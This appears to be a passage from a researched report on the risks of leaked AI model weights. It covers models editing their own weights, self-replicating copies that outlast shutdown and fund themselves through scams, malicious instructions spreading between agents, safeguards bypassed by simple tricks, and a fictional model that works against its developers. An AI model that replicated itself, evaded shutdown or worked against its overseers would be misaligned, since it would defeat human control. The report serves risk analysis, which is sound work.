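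In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz listed a more surprising result under the heading of recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly making better AI). He wrote that GPT-6 Astra could "directly and usefully edit" the weights of a large language model. His source was a 2 November post by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to improve the maths of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight model with about 800 million parameters, without running any training. Astra found a fault that made the model repeat itself and changed 0.016% of the weights to correct it. The model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

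Astra probably didn't teach the model any maths. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports that 93% of the model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit before the edit, and only 33% did afterwards. The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely got stuck. They found no meaningful improvement, because its ordinary algebra mistakes didn't come from a single fault.

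*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day check of the original work, carried out at the Alan Turing Institute in London. It cites another critic's finding that the improvement shrinks sharply when the small model uses different settings for choosing its words. It also notes that the original researchers didn't test the suggestion that the method could lead to recursive self-improvement.

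Experiments confirmed that Astra can write the weights of a tiny network that plays a simple computer game. But the network it wrote to recognise handwritten digits was right only half the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gets 82%, and ordinary training gets 97%. Astra seems to be good at writing weights when it can state the rules the network should follow, but nobody can state the rules for most of what a frontier model does.

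Astra was also editing a much smaller model. On 19 November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters had improved itself. They gave the model its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems. It could run code, try out edits, and compare its answers before and after, but it couldn't use ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it hadn't seen. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one chip.

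Fan and colleagues ran eight separate attempts at self-improvement, each starting from the original weights. They describe the model's accuracy as only rising over these sessions, but in five of the eight the model withdrew its edit and was left unchanged. They haven't shown that self-improvement compounds, which would require an improved model to be better at making the next improvement. Part of the gain also came from fixing the same kind of fault as in Astra's experiment; in one example, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times.

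Of the smaller models in the same family, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, similarly concluded that models can't yet patch large language models without doing damage elsewhere.

It is unclear how much a model understands about the weights it changes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a model may find an edit that raises a score through trial and error. This uncertainty matters less for safety than for science, since an edit found by luck can still improve the system. But trial and error takes computing power, and it works best when a quick test can measure success, as it can for maths problems but not for planning a long research project.

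For now, a thief would gain little from having a model edit weights directly, because ordinary retraining is more reliable and already removes safeguards cheaply. But the skill may improve quickly. Goworek and colleagues found that models from late 2025 could barely read weights, while models from July 2026 read them well but wrote poor networks. Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could do both well. Outsiders reported the skill before any developer did, so it may have appeared by accident. Someone who steals a frontier model might also discover abilities that its developer never tested.

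### Designing a successor

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, argue that a leak is more serious if the leaked system can keep improving afterwards. A thief could use it to build a stronger model without recruiting a team of skilled researchers. The system might invent better training methods and then use its improved abilities to invent more. Or it might write practice material, train on it, and become better at writing more. They call both ideas speculative and are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid progress.

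Their threshold for serious concern is that AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with help from only a handful of people and with little computing power. They confusingly define "little" as "less than 100x" what leading developers use for training, which taken literally could mean almost a hundred times a frontier training run, though they may have meant a hundredth of one.

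The difference between a full training run and one a hundredth of the size matters a great deal to a thief. A frontier run in 2025 might plausibly take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips do about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a week, according to MIRI's draft treaty, so they would need about 960 years for the full run and nearly ten years for the smaller one. With 1,600 chips, the smaller run would take five weeks and cost about $4 million in chip rental at $3 per chip per hour, but the full run would still take nearly ten years.

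A thief can save some of this by training the stolen model further instead of starting from nothing. But research also involves many failed experiments, and each one uses chips. A state could pay for these experiments, and perhaps a very rich criminal group could too, but someone who downloads the weights from a file-sharing site almost certainly couldn't.

Current models also have weaknesses as researchers. Clark describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. It handled the engineering, but the papers' human authors reviewed its work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts. The model had settled on an approach too early and had trouble abandoning ideas that weren't working. In the same newsletter, Clark reports that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in maths and computer science.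 But humans had chosen those problems, and mathematicians can check a proof. A thief's model would have to choose its own research questions or rely on the thief to choose them.

### One reckless recipient among thousands

Suppose 5,000 people obtain a leaked model, and each has a 0.1% chance of removing every limit on it by training away its refusals, connecting it to the internet, and letting it copy and change itself without asking anyone. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 99%. The chance would be about 39% with 500 recipients and 5% with 50.

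ChaosGPT makes the 0.1% look reasonable, perhaps even low. But a willing person must also be able to run the model. If only one recipient in 20 has enough chips, and those recipients are no more reckless than the rest, then only 250 can run it, and the chance that at least one of them is willing falls to 22%. The largest models are therefore somewhat safer in public hands than the first calculation suggests, at least until smaller imitations appear.

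These chances multiply with the chance of a leak, but some reductions can lower the combined risk much more than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model leaks to 5,000 capable recipients, a 99% chance that at least one of them removes every limit, and a 5% chance that its copies then spread faster than people can shut them down. The chance of all three is about 0.5%. Halving either the chance of a leak or the chance that the copies spread would halve that figure. Halving the number of recipients would barely help, because there would still be a 92% chance that at least one of the remaining 2,500 removes the limits.

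Each additional holder raises the first of these numbers. Agency and self-modification mostly affect the chance that the copies can spread, which is the hardest of the numbers to estimate.

### When copies outnumber shutdowns

A population of AI copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases.

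Suppose 100 copies are running, and each makes a new copy every five weeks on average. If a copy survives for an average of four weeks, it makes an average of 0.8 new copies. The first 100 copies produce 80, which produce 64, and the tenth round of copying produces about 11. The population dies out after about 500 copies in total, including the first 100.

If copies survive for six weeks instead, each leaves 1.2 successors. The tenth generation then has about 620 copies and the twentieth about 3,800. In this example, defenders who find copies two weeks sooner can make the population shrink instead of grow.

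Even above the threshold of one successor per copy, a single escaped copy would probably fail. If copying and shutdown both happen at random at steady rates, a copy that leaves 1.2 successors on average has an 83% chance of dying out along with all its descendants. Ten separate escapes would all die out only 16% of the time, and 100 almost never would. So each additional person who lets a leaked model escape makes it more likely that some copies survive.

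Self-modification could help a population of copies that would otherwise die out. In the example with 0.8 successors per copy, if each of the 500 copies had a 0.1% chance of finding a change that raised its own number of successors above one, there would be a 39% chance that at least one copy would do so. Nobody knows the real probability, and most random changes would make a copy worse, as they did to the smaller models that edited their own weights. But this is the clearest way in which self-modification and agency could have a greater effect together than either would alone.

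An outbreak can also sustain itself by spreading between different kinds of computers. Suppose an infected laptop infects, on average, 0.6 other laptops and 0.5 servers, and an infected server infects 0.6 other servers and 0.5 laptops. The outbreak would die out in either group alone, but with both groups each infection leads to an average of 1.1 new ones, so the outbreak grows.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case with made-up numbers, in which malicious instructions pass between AI agents. Two groups that are each below the threshold reach 1.092 together. Isolating the agents from one another and limiting what they can store lowers this to 0.381. At that rate, 100 infections would shrink to less than one within five generations.

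### The steps that are still hard

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute for the steps a model would need to complete to replicate itself. It would have to get money and computers, copy out its weights, start itself on a new machine, and keep running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task, and on nine of the 20 when the tasks were the hardest versions. It could rent computers from a cloud company and copy weights past simple security, but it had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep working for a long time.

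A leaked model does not need to copy its weights out of the lab, and a human accomplice can provide identification to a cloud company, so the main remaining obstacle is survival. The 2025 results probably understate what a leaked model could do now, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much weaker than the models behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines what would happen if copies of an AI got loose. It found no decisive barrier to the copies building up a large population. They could earn money from online scams, and authorities would struggle to find them if they ran on many small, hidden groups of chips. These findings come from analysis, and no public experiment has yet tested replicating copies against determined defenders.

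Money would limit the number of AI copies. The FBI recorded losses of $2.9 billion in 2023 from email scams in which criminals posed as a boss or supplier. If AI copies took 5% of that amount each year, they could rent about 5,500 H100s at $3 an hour each, enough to run about 340 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Each copy could hold many conversations at once, so together they would be a substantial criminal organisation.

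But the copies would have to compete for chips. Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that if a model running on one H100 could do a software engineer's job, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year. The same income would then pay for only about 36 copies. Copies running on hijacked computers would pay no rent, but the owners would eventually notice the extra load.

### How much of the chain anyone has demonstrated

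| Part of the claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People remove a model's safeguards and give it a free hand | Seen outside the laboratory |
| AI agents break into a real company | Seen outside the laboratory |
| A model spreads from computer to computer | Laboratory only, without active defenders |
| A system improves its scaffold over many rounds | Laboratory only |
| A model improves its own weights | Laboratory only, without gains that build on one another |
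| A model designs a better successor without human help, which then does the same | Not shown |
| Copies survive and multiply while people try to remove them | Not shown |
| A leaked frontier model does any of the last six things in this table | Not shown |

Matsuoka's warning against treating evidence for the parts of an attack as evidence for the whole also applies to leaks. A worm that spreads using a small model on an undefended network doesn't show that one using a large model would spread on a defended network, and an agent that improves its programming scores may not get better at hiding. Matsuoka was writing about dormant instructions hidden in AI agents, and found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, in which every stage of that attack had happened together.

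Self-improvement also might not run away at all, because a research feedback loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, an initial gain of 10% levels off at about 20% in total. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research aren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves. If developers with huge data centres and expert staff haven't reached that point, a thief with a few hundred chips is unlikely to get there first.

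Mowshowitz quotes a November filing in which Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Faster progress can still fall short of a self-sustaining loop, and Anthropic's progress would depend on its own chips and researchers. But a model that speeds up research at Anthropic would probably also speed up research for a government that stole it and had enough chips.

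A developer with more computing power than a thief can stay ahead and help defenders fix their software, but this doesn't prevent all the harm the thief could do. A gang could shut down a hospital without the world's best model. It might need only a one-time improvement of the kind the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved for $22,000.

A leak can fully compound risk through self-modification only if someone with thousands of chips is willing to let the stolen model change itself unsupervised. After a public leak, many people might be willing to do this, but few would have enough chips. A government might have enough, but it would usually want the model to keep following orders. It might give up some of that control if it feared that a rival was about to overtake it.

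## How much time a leak takes away

Other developers may soon match a leaked model by themselves, in which case the leak only brings the danger forward by some months. People who expect this tend to see leaks as a temporary problem. Others think the lost months would have given the world time to prepare, or the leading developer time to be careful.

Suppose a leaked model lets criminals carry out ten serious attacks a month, and an equally good open-weight model will appear in five months. Over those five months, defenders steadily reduce the number of attacks from ten a month to four. The leak then causes about 35 attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened. After that it adds none, because criminals could do the same damage with the open model. If the open model were one month away, the leak would cause nine or ten extra attacks.

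### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. Edwards and Emberson used this index to compare open-weight and closed models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier.

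The size of the gap depends on how "clearly better" is defined. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times, using a different random selection of test results each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is generous to the open model. When they instead required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

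They also found that the best closed model was on average 8 points ahead, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The true gap may be larger, since closed developers don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. One has about 20 computers and requires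 a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while Epoch averaged over every day. The choice affects the result because an open model falls another day behind each day until a better one replaces it. By October, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared it with closed models on a hacking version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

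Other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found in April that open models were about 5.7 months behind on hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, got 4.4 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

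The gap in one skill can be much larger than the average gap. AISI and its American counterpart tested how well Kimi K3 could turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. A thief who mainly wanted to break into browsers would therefore gain more from stealing one of those American models than the four-month average suggests.

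A group that has a model's weights also needs enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower on another index. Small groups therefore wait longer for an open model they can run, but most of them couldn't run a stolen frontier model either.

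A reasonable estimate is that a leaked model would be available for four to seven months before an equally capable one could be obtained legally. This assumes that companies keep publishing their weights. If China stopped its developers from releasing their best weights, nobody could say when a public equivalent would appear, and a leak would matter much more.

### Catching up by asking questions

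Rivals can also catch up through distillation, by training their own models on a better model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, exchanging more than 16 million messages with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of those messages to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

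Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which makes good training material. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

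Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to requests, and tips from other companies. It hasn't published the underlying records, and it argues in the same post that the copying is a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. In September 2026, US agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies.

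It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says the progress depends on it "in significant part". But by Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected almost 90 times as many answers as DeepSeek, and both had models among the top 15 on a leading performance ranking. DeepSeek must have gained much of its ability in other ways, unless it chose its questions extraordinarily well.

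Distillation copies only a model's outputs, so it doesn't give the copier the training code. If the original model refuses to write attack code, the copy has few examples from which to learn that skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so badly on browser attacks, which would be a natural explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

Someone distilling a model also needs access to it, while a thief could take one that nobody outside the company can use. Someone who stole Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff first got it, in February 2026, would have had it for more than six months before the public got a similar model, GLM-5.3. Distillation therefore weakens the case for worrying about leaks of models on sale much more than it does for internal models.

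### Whether defenders can use the time

Anthropic used its lead with Mythos Preview to help defenders, and the organisations it selected found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's scores also put GLM-5.3 fairly close to Mythos Preview at hacking.

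If someone had leaked Mythos Preview in April, criminals could have looked for the same 10,000 flaws at the same time as defenders. This is the best evidence that a head start of a few months helps defenders.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, though. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix before users can install it may therefore give attackers a head start.

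Attackers also change their methods faster than most defenders can. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Five months might be enough for a browser company with automatic updates but not for a hospital with old equipment. Preparing for an engineered virus could take years, so five months of extra warning would achieve little.

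A delay is still valuable even if the danger is coming anyway and nobody uses the extra time to prepare. If a model creates a 0.1% chance of a terrible attack each month, delaying it by five months avoids about half a percentage point of risk.

### A lead the developer may not have

Developers can also use a lead to test a model for longer or delay building the next one. Yudkowsky wanted a lead of at least a year for this, but the measured gaps are much shorter. The gap between American competitors may also matter more than the gap to open models. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch's index and Google's was three points behind. Anthropic couldn't have paused for four months then without expecting an American competitor to pass it, so it didn't have a lead that a leak could take away.

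This objection is weaker if the American companies slow down together, by agreement or by law. Then they only need to be ahead of foreign developers, and their lead over China's best models is the time they have for slowing down. If China had stolen the best American model, they might have almost no time. The government would also find it much harder to persuade them to slow down.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the fictional scenario that Dean's security forecast accompanies, describes a theft of this kind. An American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. It therefore has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for the next one, which may be too well protected to steal.

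It waits until February 2027, then uses an insider's access to steal the weights of Agent-2, which has roughly tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Another AI detects the unusual traffic and OpenBrain tells the White House, but the weights are gone. DeepCent now has an AI researcher as good as OpenBrain's, though it has fewer chips and needs time to get the model running efficiently.

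The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has isolated its main data centre. Soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and uses its copies of Agent-2 to build a better model.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and in October a memo about these signs leaks. DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. In one of the story's two endings, the committee carries on with quick fixes, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it switches to safer models that humans can understand better, and the government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power so that it can stay ahead.

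The scenario gives a useful account of the thief's choice and of how a theft can lead to military threats. It is less convincing as evidence that theft makes developers careless, because losing a lead makes a developer less careful only if it would have used some of that lead for safety. OpenBrain was further ahead before the theft and used that lead to go faster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

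*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to work out how careful the winner of an AI race would be. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and whoever finishes first decides the outcome for everyone. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's ability, which the model picks at random between zero and some maximum.
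- *s* is the amount of safety work a team chooses to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything possible). If that team wins, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *s*.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a catastrophe at 0.

Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. When two teams can see each other's progress, the leader does as much safety work as it can without tempting the other to overtake it. If the leader's advantage in ability is Δ, this amount is:

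*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose all possible safety work takes 12 months, the leader is four months ahead, and each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. In the formula, Δ is then 4/12, *e* is 0.5, and *s* is two-thirds, so the leader does eight months of safety work and the chance of catastrophe is one in three.

The follower could win only by doing less than four months of safety work, which would give it at best a one-third chance of a safe victory, worth 1. Letting the leader win is equally good for the follower, because it gives a two-thirds chance of an outcome worth 0.5. If the leader did even a week more safety work, the follower would do better by skimping on safety and overtaking it.

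If a leak cuts the lead to two months, the leader does only four months of safety work, and the chance of catastrophe rises to two in three. In this example, each month of lead lost adds about 17 percentage points to the risk, until the lead is gone and catastrophe is certain.

The danger also increases when there are more teams and when teams know more about one another's progress. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe when the teams' abilities are spread at random over 12 months and enmity is still 0.5.

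| What the teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's progress, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's progress | 42% | 67% |

The leader's average lead over the second team shrinks as more teams compete, from four months with two teams to two months with five. Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team has to plan for an average race.

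In this model, a leak can therefore do harm in three ways. It shortens the lead, it may bring in a team that couldn't otherwise have competed, and once people discover it, everyone knows the race is close.

If nobody discovers the theft, the leader in the example still thinks it is four months ahead and carries on with its eight months of safety work. A thief that has caught up and knows this can win by doing slightly less than eight months. The chance of catastrophe stays at about one in three, though the thief wins instead of the leader. If the leader discovers the theft, both teams drop their safety work and the chance rises to 100%. This result assumes that the thief is as good at safety as the developer and wants to do as much safety work as it can without losing the race, so it would be rash to conclude that companies should hide thefts.

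The model also assumes that teams can't negotiate and that safety work has no benefit except avoiding catastrophe, although in reality customers also prefer products that work properly. It is hard to believe that two governments would keep racing if both knew that a tie meant certain death. But the exact numbers don't affect the central result that a team which cares about winning will do less safety work when its rival is closer.

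### If AI speeds up AI research

The value of a month's lead depends on how much AI progress happens in that month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's general index in November. The best models in October had scored 169. If AI tripled the speed of research, a four-month lag would amount to a year of progress at today's pace.

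The feedback loops in AI research don't yet sustain themselves, but research could become much faster even without that. Suppose a leading project is four months ahead of its rival when its newest model triples its pace of research. The rival has fewer chips, so an equally good model would only double its pace. The leader works for six months and then stops to examine what it has built.

Without a theft, the rival takes four months to build a model as good as the leader's was at the start, then works at double speed for the remaining two months. It is then 14 months of ordinary progress behind, and at double speed needs seven months to catch up. If it had stolen the model at the start, it would be only six months of ordinary progress behind and would catch up in three. The theft would therefore shorten the longest safe pause from seven months to three.

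The loss is four months, the same as the original lead, because the theft started the rival four months early. Faster research hasn't lengthened the lead in calendar time, but it has changed how much safety research fits into it. If AI also tripled the speed of safety research, those four months would have been worth a year of safety research at today's speed.

Some safety work can't go three times as fast. A test of how a model behaves over three months takes three months, and people still need time to read the results and argue about them. Hospitals would install updates at about the same speed as before, while the models they had to defend against improved three times as quickly.
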